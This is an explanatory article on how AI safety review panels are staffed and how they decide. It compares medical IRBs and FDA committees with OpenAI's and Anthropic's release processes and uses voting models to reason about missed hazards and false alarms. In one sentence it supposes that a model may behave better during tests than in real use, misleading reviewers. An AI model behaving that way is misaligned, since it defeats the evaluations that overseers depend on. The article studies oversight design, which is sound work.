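# Multidisciplinary AI safety review panels: who sits on them and how they decide

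## What a safety review panel is and the mistakes it can make

A safety review panel is a standing group that judges whether a project or product is safe enough to proceed. Hospitals, universities and drug regulators have relied on such panels for decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI and Anthropic, now put new models through internal review before release. A panel reviewing a new model might include several engineers, who know how the model works and what the tests measured, as well as a lawyer, a physician and someone from outside the company.

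A technical member of a panel has training in the field used to build the product under review, which for AI means machine learning or security engineering. A non-technical member brings other expertise, such as law, medicine, ethics or the experience of the people the product will affect. A cardiologist is therefore a technical member of a panel on a heart drug but a non-technical member of a panel on a chatbot. An outside member is anyone the organisation under review does not employ. Outside members can be engineers too, so a panel full of outsiders can still have only one kind of training.

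Little research exists on AI safety review panels. Most of the evidence on real panels comes from three older kinds of medical panel, which differ in who sits on them and how much power they hold.

### Three panels from medicine

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Congress began requiring IRBs in 1974 at institutions that seek federal health money to study people, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress acted after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and went almost thirty years without offering them penicillin.

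The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, sets the requirements for each board's membership. The current text is on eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Each board needs at least five members "with varying backgrounds", including at least one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The text doesn't bar one person from filling both the nonscientific and the unaffiliated seat, so four hospital researchers and a retired teacher from the town would satisfy those conditions. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. The institution's officials may reject a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has not approved.

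An AI company could copy that veto, but the scope of the boards' review transfers less well. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. An AI release panel has nearly the opposite job, because much of what could go wrong with a model happens after release, to people who never agreed to take part.

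A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a small independent committee that sees a clinical trial's interim results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers the name data monitoring committee, as in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), lists clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know trials as essential members. Bioethicists and patient advocates "may make important contributions to some" boards. All members should be independent of the sponsor and experienced in clinical research.

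A DSMB is thus mostly technical by design. Its strength comes from its independence and from data that almost nobody else sees, namely results by treatment group while the trial is still running. A panel judging an unreleased AI model has test results, but no group of users to compare with a similar group of non-users.

The work of FDA advisory committees most resembles a release decision, since they often consider whether a finished product should reach the market. FDA appoints outside experts to more than 30 of these committees, which discuss and vote in public. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the two that review opioids each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. Temporary experts can join for a single meeting, and FDA invited an average of about 29 members to each of 17 meetings scheduled for these committees between June 2018 and May 2025.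 The votes are not binding, and FDA describes them as recommendations that it generally follows but may reject.

FDA also decides when to consult its committees. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* counted only seven committee meetings that year, compared with a yearly average of 12 from 2021 to 2024. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) reported that by July 2026 a new acting commissioner had decided to restore their routine use. In September, FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies. An AI company that sets up its own panel has the same discretion unless it writes down when the panel must meet. The big difference is that a company's internal panel advises the manufacturer, while an FDA committee advises a regulator with power over the manufacturer.

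### Five steps to a decision

A panel decision passes through roughly five steps, and membership could matter at each of them for a different reason.

Someone first prepares the evidence. An IRB works largely from a study plan that the researcher wrote, although it may send an observer to watch how the team obtains consent. A DSMB works from tables that a statistical centre produces, and CTTI recommends that members be free to order further analyses without telling the sponsor. A mixed panel could change what evidence is gathered. For example, a physician might want to know how a chatbot answers someone who describes an overdose, which a security engineer might never think to test. But members need to be able to request new evidence before the deadline, so a panel that receives a finished summary the night before loses most of the benefit of having a mix of experts.

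Each member then reads the file and forms a view alone. Differences in training should help most obviously at this stage, because each reader knows about different past failures. The risk is that a non-technical member cannot tell a strong test from a weak one. The Common Rule allows for gaps in knowledge by letting an IRB invite specialists, who may assist in the review but may not vote.

In the discussion that follows, members may or may not share facts that only they know. Robert Romanchuk, an IRB chair, explains in ACRP's *Shining a Light on IRB Decisions* that he planned a mock meeting for researchers partly to show how hard it is to get every member to voice an opinion. Members may also defer, which means adopting a colleague's judgement because of that colleague's standing or expertise instead of relying on their own assessment. Deference is often sensible, and a lawyer is probably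 right to defer to an engineer about whether a filter works. But a lawyer who defers on everything adds nothing to the panel. Recordings of IRB meetings can help show how much members defer.

The panel must then combine its members' views, usually by a vote, which can leave minority views with little influence. A five-member IRB can meet with three members present, as long as one is a nonscientist, and can approve a study by two votes to one. The nonscientist must therefore attend but can be outvoted. If the unaffiliated member is a different person, that member need not attend at all. In 2008, FDA adopted simultaneous voting so that members would not appear to sway one another. This helps reduce social pressure during the vote, but by then the members have already heard each other talk.

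One member's vote matters most when a panel is closely split. In July 2026, an FDA committee voted 8–6, with one abstention, to recommend two peptides for a list of drugs eligible for bulk compounding, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have tied. Panel members can also bring outside interests as well as qualifications. BioCentury had noted that seven members of the compounding panel had ties to peptide businesses.

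Finally, someone with authority acts. A panel's membership shapes the outcome directly if the panel holds a veto, as an IRB does, but an advisory panel's membership matters only as far as the decision-maker listens. CTTI's recommendations make a DSMB's advice somewhat harder to ignore. Under them, a sponsor that overrules its board should send regulators and IRBs the board's written advice along with its own reasons, and those bodies may then act independently.

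### Missed hazards and false alarms

A panel can make two kinds of mistake. A missed hazard is when it clears something dangerous, and a false alarm is when it blocks or delays something acceptably safe. Both do harm. A false alarm about a good drug leaves patients without it, and one about an AI model may withhold a useful tool or delay a security fix.

A panel's procedure can make one kind of mistake more likely than the other. Under the Common Rule, a single experienced reviewer may approve certain studies of minimal risk or ask for changes, but only the full board may refuse a study. One person's mistake is therefore enough to approve a hazardous study but not to refuse a safe one. That may be reasonable for low-risk work, but an AI company that borrowed the procedure would need to be confident that it could recognise low-risk releases in advance.

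Changing a panel's membership can also shift the balance between missed hazards and false alarms without improving anyone's judgement. If a panel adds two members who vote no whenever they feel unsure, it will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. The panel is then more cautious, which may be what its owner wants, but it is no better at telling dangerous products from safe ones. To show that varied expertise improves judgement, a study would have to find fewer mistakes of one kind without a matching rise in the other.

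That is hard to show, because the numbers that panels routinely produce do not measure either mistake. Two panels that each review 100 products, ten of them dangerous, would have the same 90% approval rate if one blocked the ten dangerous products and the other blocked ten safe ones instead. More generally, if a share *p* of submissions is dangerous, and a panel misses a share *m* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, its approval rate is *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). An outside observer knows the approval rate but not *p*, *m* or *f*.

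Speed is also a poor guide to how well a panel works. A fast panel may be efficient or careless, and some delays are outside its control. When Pennsylvania State University's IRB staff cut their own turnaround time, they found that researchers had started taking longer to reply. Rachel Lally, who oversees the programme, described this at a federal meeting in October 2024 and concluded that efficiency is different from effectiveness (OHRP and FDA, *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024).

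Agreement between panels doesn't prove that their decisions are right, because two boards can miss the same problem. Two boards that reach opposite verdicts on the same study may also both be right. Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University, who studied three IRBs at work, told the same meeting that boards often follow their own past decisions, much as courts follow precedent, so each may be consistent by its own standards. Romanchuk makes a similar point about rules that leave terms such as "appropriate protections" open to interpretation.

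### Fifty years without a measure

IRBs have faced this problem for half a century. In 2023 GAO found that the two agencies that oversee them, FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had never assessed how well the boards protect people, although official bodies had been urging the government to work on ways to measure this since 1998. GAO explained that no validated measure existed, that money for the research was short, and that a board's contribution is difficult to separate from that of the researchers, the institution and the sponsor. Federal agencies had considered a central database of adverse events, partly to compare boards, but dropped it after many commenters doubted that the data would be valid for that purpose.

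The agencies did check compliance. About 96 percent of FDA's inspections of IRBs between fiscal years 2010 and 2021 found nothing serious enough for regulatory action. When FDA did send warning or restriction letters, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Good records make a board easier to audit, but a board that keeps them can still approve a dangerous study.

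An older test came closer to measuring judgement. GAO's investigators invented a medical device, wrote a study plan for it and approached three independent IRBs. GAO reported in 2009 that one board, which later closed, had approved the plan. Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the method has the rare advantage that the examiner knows the right answer before the panel meets. GAO listed mock study plans among the approaches worth exploring, and they aren't specific to medicine. A company could plant a known flaw in a safety file and see whether its panel found it.

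GAO recommended that the agencies bring people together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate. That effort culminated in the October 2024 meeting, where speakers discussed four possible measures: checks on studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, the experience of research participants, and the quality of a board's deliberations. Each had a clear weakness. The case for accreditation, for example, included a survey in which 73 percent of respondents said that it strengthened protection, but the respondents were all administrators of accredited programmes, and only 103 of the 253 people approached had responded.

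Luke Gelinas, a senior IRB chair at the review company Advarra, objected to counting harms because chance plays a part, so participants may be harmed after an excellent review or escape harm after a terrible one. He proposed asking whether the board's conclusion was justified given the information it had at the time. Stark suggested examining the "warrants", or grounds, that members give for their opinions, and whose warrants their colleagues take seriously. Both ideas suit AI panels, where serious accidents may be rare and a year without one proves little. But Holly Taylor, the bioethicist who chaired the meeting, said nobody yet knew how to measure any of the proposed components well. GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented, although the government adopted no new measure.

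The difficulty is probably greater with AI. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, enough for useful comparisons if anyone had a way to measure how well they work. Only a handful of companies review the most capable AI models, and each model differs from the last. Claims about what makes a good AI panel therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether members speak, whether they change a decision and whether groups in experiments find the right answer.

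Some people think varied expertise helps a panel because a lawyer, a physician or a member of an affected group will notice hazards that engineers overlook. Sceptics reply that the technical members decide anyway, since they understand the evidence and everyone else defers to them. Others worry about any committee, whatever its membership, because people tend to do less, or feel less answerable, when others share the duty (diffusion of responsibility). They would rather have one named person answer for the decision.

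## Who sits on AI companies' review panels and who makes the decision

Executives make the release decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal panel advises the chief executive, and a board committee can stop a release. Anthropic's policy does not set up an internal advisory panel. The company's chief executive and one designated officer decide together and need wider approval only in special cases. Neither company's published rules reserve a seat for any profession, whereas the Common Rule requires every IRB to include a nonscientist.

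### OpenAI's path from test results to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules for the company's main safety review. The review covers only harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harms: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders", oversees the process.

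If OpenAI trains a model that knows a great deal of biology, staff run automated tests before release. Each test has a threshold, set in advance, and a score that reaches it suggests the model may have become dangerous. The first danger level, called High, is the point at which a model could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group must consider how good the tests were as well as the scores. It can then decide that the model has reached the danger level, decide that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

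A model that has reached the level also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the protections inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which should discourage some false alarms. To guard against missed hazards, OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a danger level when it could not rule out that they had, as it reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026.

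The SAG sends its recommendation to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so it cannot block a release by objecting or by declining to give an opinion.

Leadership also chooses the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI wants the group to offer "a diversity of perspectives", but the framework lists no required fields, no minimum size and no voting rule. A group of engineers from different departments could satisfy the framework. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a lawyer or physician on the SAG would have to persuade the chair.

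The SAG can ask independent specialists for opinions to use as evidence, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI notes that these specialists might be experts in a field such as biological risk and know little about AI. Like the specialists an IRB may invite, they advise but take no part in the decision.

The framework dates from April 2025, and parts of it are out of date. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical, the level above High, and expected to revise the framework before any model reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite had begun in August 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected that the company was improvising safeguards it should have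 written down beforehand. A review panel in that position has to set the standard while applying it, so the decision depends more than usual on its members' judgement.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which assesses these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

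### The board committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is above the chief executive. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The SSC has become more independent since OpenAI created it. The first version made recommendations to the full board and included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who was therefore helping to oversee management's decisions. After a 90-day review, OpenAI replaced it with a group of four directors from outside management. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief them on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release.

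The SSC's formal power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee could review decisions and demand information, but the board held the power to reverse them. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements let the SSC itself require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested a delay.

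When OpenAI appointed Kolter, it noted that he directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and studies AI safety and the robustness of machine learning systems. The other three original independent members were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) still described a four-person panel in November 2025.

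Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five members if the others have stayed. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI act in line with human interests, and has evaluated AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would remain a senior government adviser but, in that role, recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

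The SSC has a more varied membership than the SAG's rules require for the SAG. It has at least two technical members, Kolter and Christiano, as well as a lawyer, a former general and a technology executive. It has no physician, ethicist or representative of users, though Kolter told the Associated Press that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article gave a chatbot that damages people's mental health as an example. The committee has to get expertise on such issues from OpenAI's staff or from advisers, such as the company's separate council on well-being.

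Christiano comes from a field that Kolter already represented, but his appointment may still change what the committee worries about. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said the industry was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Two people with the same training can disagree greatly on such a question, so members' professions are only a rough guide to how varied a panel's judgements will be.

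None of the five members works for OpenAI, but most have other ties to the company. Christiano led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the board of the business that the SSC oversees. The restructuring agreements required OpenAI to find a second director within a year who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not yet done so. Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

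The coalition was also concerned that SSC members are part-time and that it could find no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them. Without such staff, the committee depends heavily on what management tells it. However, Kolter testified that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that this had delayed the model.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

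Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses together the risks of all models publicly available at the time and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

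Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve the development or deployment plans that follow from it.

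Besides signing off reports, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it when its meaning is unclear, checks major contracts against it and handles complaints that someone has broken it. Because one person holds so many duties, Anthropic lets staff report violations to at least one other executive. If a complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients.

The policy does not specify which fields the drafters and critics should come from, who appoints the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. It does require staff to send the internal feedback to the decision-makers with the report, so they can see a specialist's objection even if it did not change the draft.

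Under the current policy, once the two executives have approved a report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT therefore normally learns of a decision after the executives have made it. This oversight body can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its membership was mostly non-technical at first. Of the first five trustees, announced in 2023, four ran policy, health or charitable organisations. The fifth was Christiano, who left the following year.

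Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must explicitly approve a Risk Report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. For example, Anthropic might accept that a model could help someone plan a cyberattack but reason that the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Several companies could each make that argument while the total danger kept growing, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. But the policy doesn't specify who at Anthropic judges whether the argument played a major role.

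By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards without separate board approval if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and find that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides, as it does for releases. OpenAI's chief executive therefore has more control over the review process than Anthropic's, at least on paper.

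### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare that the public version leaves out that much.

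The first condition is much harder to meet. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". A less capable model needs no external review under this rule, even if Anthropic heavily redacts the report.

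Since April 2026, when version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. The same update gave the LTBT the power to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They also need enough other sources of income and reputation to be candid. They must have significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead. The company may divide a report among several reviewers according to their subject knowledge, as long as at least one of them sees each section. The rules do not require non-technical expertise, and a public health official who had never evaluated an AI model would probably not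 qualify alone.

The timing limits what reviewers can change. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the LTBT receive it, normally after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can influence the next decision or embarrass the company about the last one, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the LTBT consider a report.

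Reviewers receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads readers. Until July 2026, it promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version.

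A separate outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. It does not check whether the decisions were sound, a limitation shared by the FDA's inspections of IRBs.

According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators and giving them access to systems, staff and documents similar to what an employee has. GovAI recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. Their access would help them find evidence that a company's staff had missed or left out, but it would not by itself give them a seat on any review panel.

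### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have also left the decision inside the company. Under a framework published in February 2025, Google DeepMind's plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, including one on the safety of advanced AI and another on responsibility and safety. Microsoft's framework of the same month gave the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Meta's framework came closest to asking for varied expertise. It provided for a multidisciplinary team of reviewers "as needed", but left staff to judge when a model needed such a review, and a leadership team decided on release.

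Documents like these can change quickly. Anthropic's policy reached its ninth version in less than three years.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, how it uses outside assessors, and which internal governance practices ensure that it follows its own rules. The law does not require a review panel or specify who should sit on one, so a company could comply by making either one executive or a large committee responsible.

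The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about roles. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A board committee or another suitable independent body can oversee the risks. The Code also calls for the teams that test models to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biology for biological weapons. It doesn't call for a similar mix among the people who oversee the decision.

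OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of requirements. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees severe risks for European purposes, alongside the SSC's role. The framework contains no procedure for disagreements between the board and the SSC. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts but doesn't have to.

Not For Private Gain considers this document a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The coalition points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for violating the newer document, which does not repeat the SAG's specific duties to judge danger levels and safeguards. OpenAI (2026) had already said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. It is unclear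 whether that reference makes the SAG's role legally enforceable.

The newer document is broader in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the older document's. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Judging that risk requires knowledge of politics and psychology, but neither document requires anyone with that knowledge to take part.

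### How the bodies compare

| Body | Who sits | Who chooses them | What they read | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Company leaders; fields unspecified | Chief executive or designee | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Advise; leadership can overrule or proceed without them |
| OpenAI leadership | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive picks any designee | SAG's recommendation and reasons | Decide, subject to the SSC and the board |
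| OpenAI's SSC | Part-time directors with backgrounds in machine learning, business, the military and law | Drawn from the Foundation's board | Management briefings and data they request | Require safeguards or halt a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | Two company officers | Policy does not specify who appoints the RSO | Risk Report, internal feedback and any outside feedback | Decide, except where the board and LTBT must also approve |
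| Anthropic's board and LTBT | Directors and trustees; fields unspecified in the policy | LTBT appoints some directors | Risk Report, decision and internal feedback | Receive notice; must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Outside specialists in evaluating AI risks | Anthropic, with the LTBT's approval | Risk Report with few or no redactions | Publish comments; cannot block a release |

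The public sees little of how these bodies apply their written rules. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and to keep internal records of the SAG's decisions, and employees may request a summary. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions. Neither company commits to publishing minutes, vote counts or dissenting opinions. By contrast, an FDA advisory committee debates and votes in public.

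Even the SSC's powers are partly hidden. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the board document that defines them, and to disclose when the committee has delayed a release or required new safeguards. Kolter's testimony gave the number of formal requests but not the models involved or the reasons. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether the lawyer on the committee noticed something that the machine learning researchers missed.

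## The case that varied expertise catches more hazards

Supporters of mixed panels argue that people with the same training tend to overlook the same dangers. If one security engineer doesn't think to test how a chatbot answers someone who describes an overdose, a second probably won't either.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), apply this idea to AI companies. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also want members to differ in gender, race and home region, and to represent historically marginalised communities. One practical reason is that varied perspectives make a board more likely to identify risks that have no precedent. No checklist covers such risks, so finding them depends on what the reviewers know.

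Besides reading reports, members of the board that Schuett and colleagues describe could compare the company's list of risks with a standard taxonomy and point out gaps, try to get around a safety filter themselves, or commission outside testers. Schuett and colleagues see this as a "layer of defense" on top of the company's own checks. They warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board, and that a poor choice of members can make it fail. Google closed an outside AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over who was on it.

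Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommend a "Swiss cheese-style" stack of safeguards, including a new oversight board, for models that companies use internally. Each safeguard has holes, and a hazard gets through where the holes line up, so extra layers help only if they fail in different places. Reviewers with identical training are likely to miss the same hazards.

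### Longino on hidden assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino gave a more general version of the argument in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She pointed out that scientists need background assumptions to decide what their data are evidence for. For example, anthropologists who believed that men's hunting drove human evolution took ancient chipped stones to be hunting tools. Others, who thought women's gathering mattered more, took similar stones to be tools for digging up and preparing plants.

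If everyone in a group shares an assumption, nobody has to defend it, and the group may not notice it. Longino therefore thought that objectivity depends on criticism between people with different assumptions, and that one scientist cannot achieve it alone, however careful. The same problem could arise in a release review. For example, a test in which a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests supports release only if real users ask in roughly the same ways as the testers. A detective who has interviewed fraudsters may have good reason to doubt that they do.

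Longino thought that a community needs more than variety. It also needs recognised places for criticism, some shared standards, members who change their views in response to criticism, and enough equality that nobody wins an argument through power alone. Anthropic's rule that internal feedback must reach the executives along with each Risk Report provides a place for criticism, but it cannot guarantee that the executives take the criticism seriously. Longino was also describing scientific communities, which can argue about an assumption for decades, while a release panel may have only a few days.

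### The cost of a shared blind spot

A simple calculation shows how much shared training could matter. Suppose each dangerous system has one hazard, and each of five reviewers catches 30% of hazards. If their successes are independent, all five miss a given hazard with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so together they catch about 83%.

Now suppose all five are engineers whose training makes them miss the same 40% of hazards, and each catches half of the rest. Each engineer still catches 30% of all hazards, but together they catch 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 58%, so the panel misses more than twice as many as before. Adding more engineers with the same training would barely help, because even fifty could not catch more than 60%.

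Replacing one of the five engineers with someone from another field who catches 30% of hazards of every kind would raise the total caught from 58% to about 69%. In this example, a newcomer who caught more than about 4% of hazards would still be more useful than the fifth engineer, because the other four already catch nearly everything an engineer can see.

The percentages are invented, and the real overlap between reviewers could be larger or smaller. The calculation also counts a hazard as caught once one person notices it, but that person must still speak up and persuade the others, which experiments on groups suggest is far from certain.

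### The price in false alarms

If one member's concern is enough to stop a release, the panel will also stop many safe systems. Suppose each of the five members raises a false alarm on 5% of safe systems, independently of the others. The panel then stops about 23% of safe systems (1 − 0.95^5).

Members with the same training would probably raise many of the same false alarms, so a uniform panel would stop fewer safe systems. If their false alarms were all the same, the panel would stop only 5% of safe systems. So under this rule, a varied panel would catch more hazards partly because it objects more often.

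Requiring two objections would cut the independent reviewers' false alarms from 23% to about 2%, but it would also cut the share of hazards they stop from 83% to about 47%. It may be better to let any member demand an investigation, and to decide whether to block the release only after seeing the results. About 23% of safe systems would still face a delay, but most could then go ahead. This works only if the panel can tell from the investigation whether a hazard is real, and it may depend on its technical members to do so.

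### When majorities beat individuals

Many panels vote, and the classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and assumes that each voter has the same probability *p*, greater than one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. This probability rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right about 84% of the time.

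Safety panels may not meet the theorem's competence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a more realistic version of the theorem, which requires jurors to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Safety reviewers would have to be right more often than not about both dangerous and safe systems. The reviewers in the example don't meet this condition because they catch only 30% of hazards.

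A panel's overall accuracy can hide its failure to catch dangerous systems. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and each reviewer catches 30% of the dangerous systems and correctly clears 95% of the safe ones. A single reviewer is right 88.5% of the time, and a majority vote of five independent reviewers is right 91.5% of the time. The majority vote is more accurate overall because it raises almost no false alarms, but it catches only 16% of the dangerous systems, about half as many as a single reviewer.

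Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may still have read the same evidence and learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such common causes usually make errors coincide. If the five members who are each right 70% of the time judged independently in only half of all cases and shared one reading of the evidence in the rest, the majority's accuracy would fall from 84% to about 77%.

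Varied training can reduce errors that come from shared methods, but it helps less with errors that come from shared evidence. If a model behaves better during tests than in use, a physician and an engineer who read the same test report may both be misled. If the shared evidence is misleading in one case in ten, even a very large panel will be wrong about that often. Members with different training therefore help more if they can also gather different evidence.

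Adding members can make a vote less accurate. If three engineers are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. Add two members who are right only 55% of the time, and the figure drops to about 85%. Those two might still help spot hazards, since any extra danger they notice adds to the list without cancelling anyone else's contribution. A panel could therefore collect concerns from every member but give specialists more weight when it votes on a technical question.

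### Hong and Page's diverse problem solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made the bolder claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 people picked at random. They argue that the random group can do better, because the top scorers tend to approach a problem in the same way and get stuck in the same places.

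They tested the idea with a computer simulation in which problem solvers searched for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each assigned a random value up to 100. Each solver could look ahead by three fixed distances, such as 1, 4 and 11 points. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of the three distances led to one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value. With distances of up to 12 points, a group of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while a group of ten chosen at random reached 94.5.

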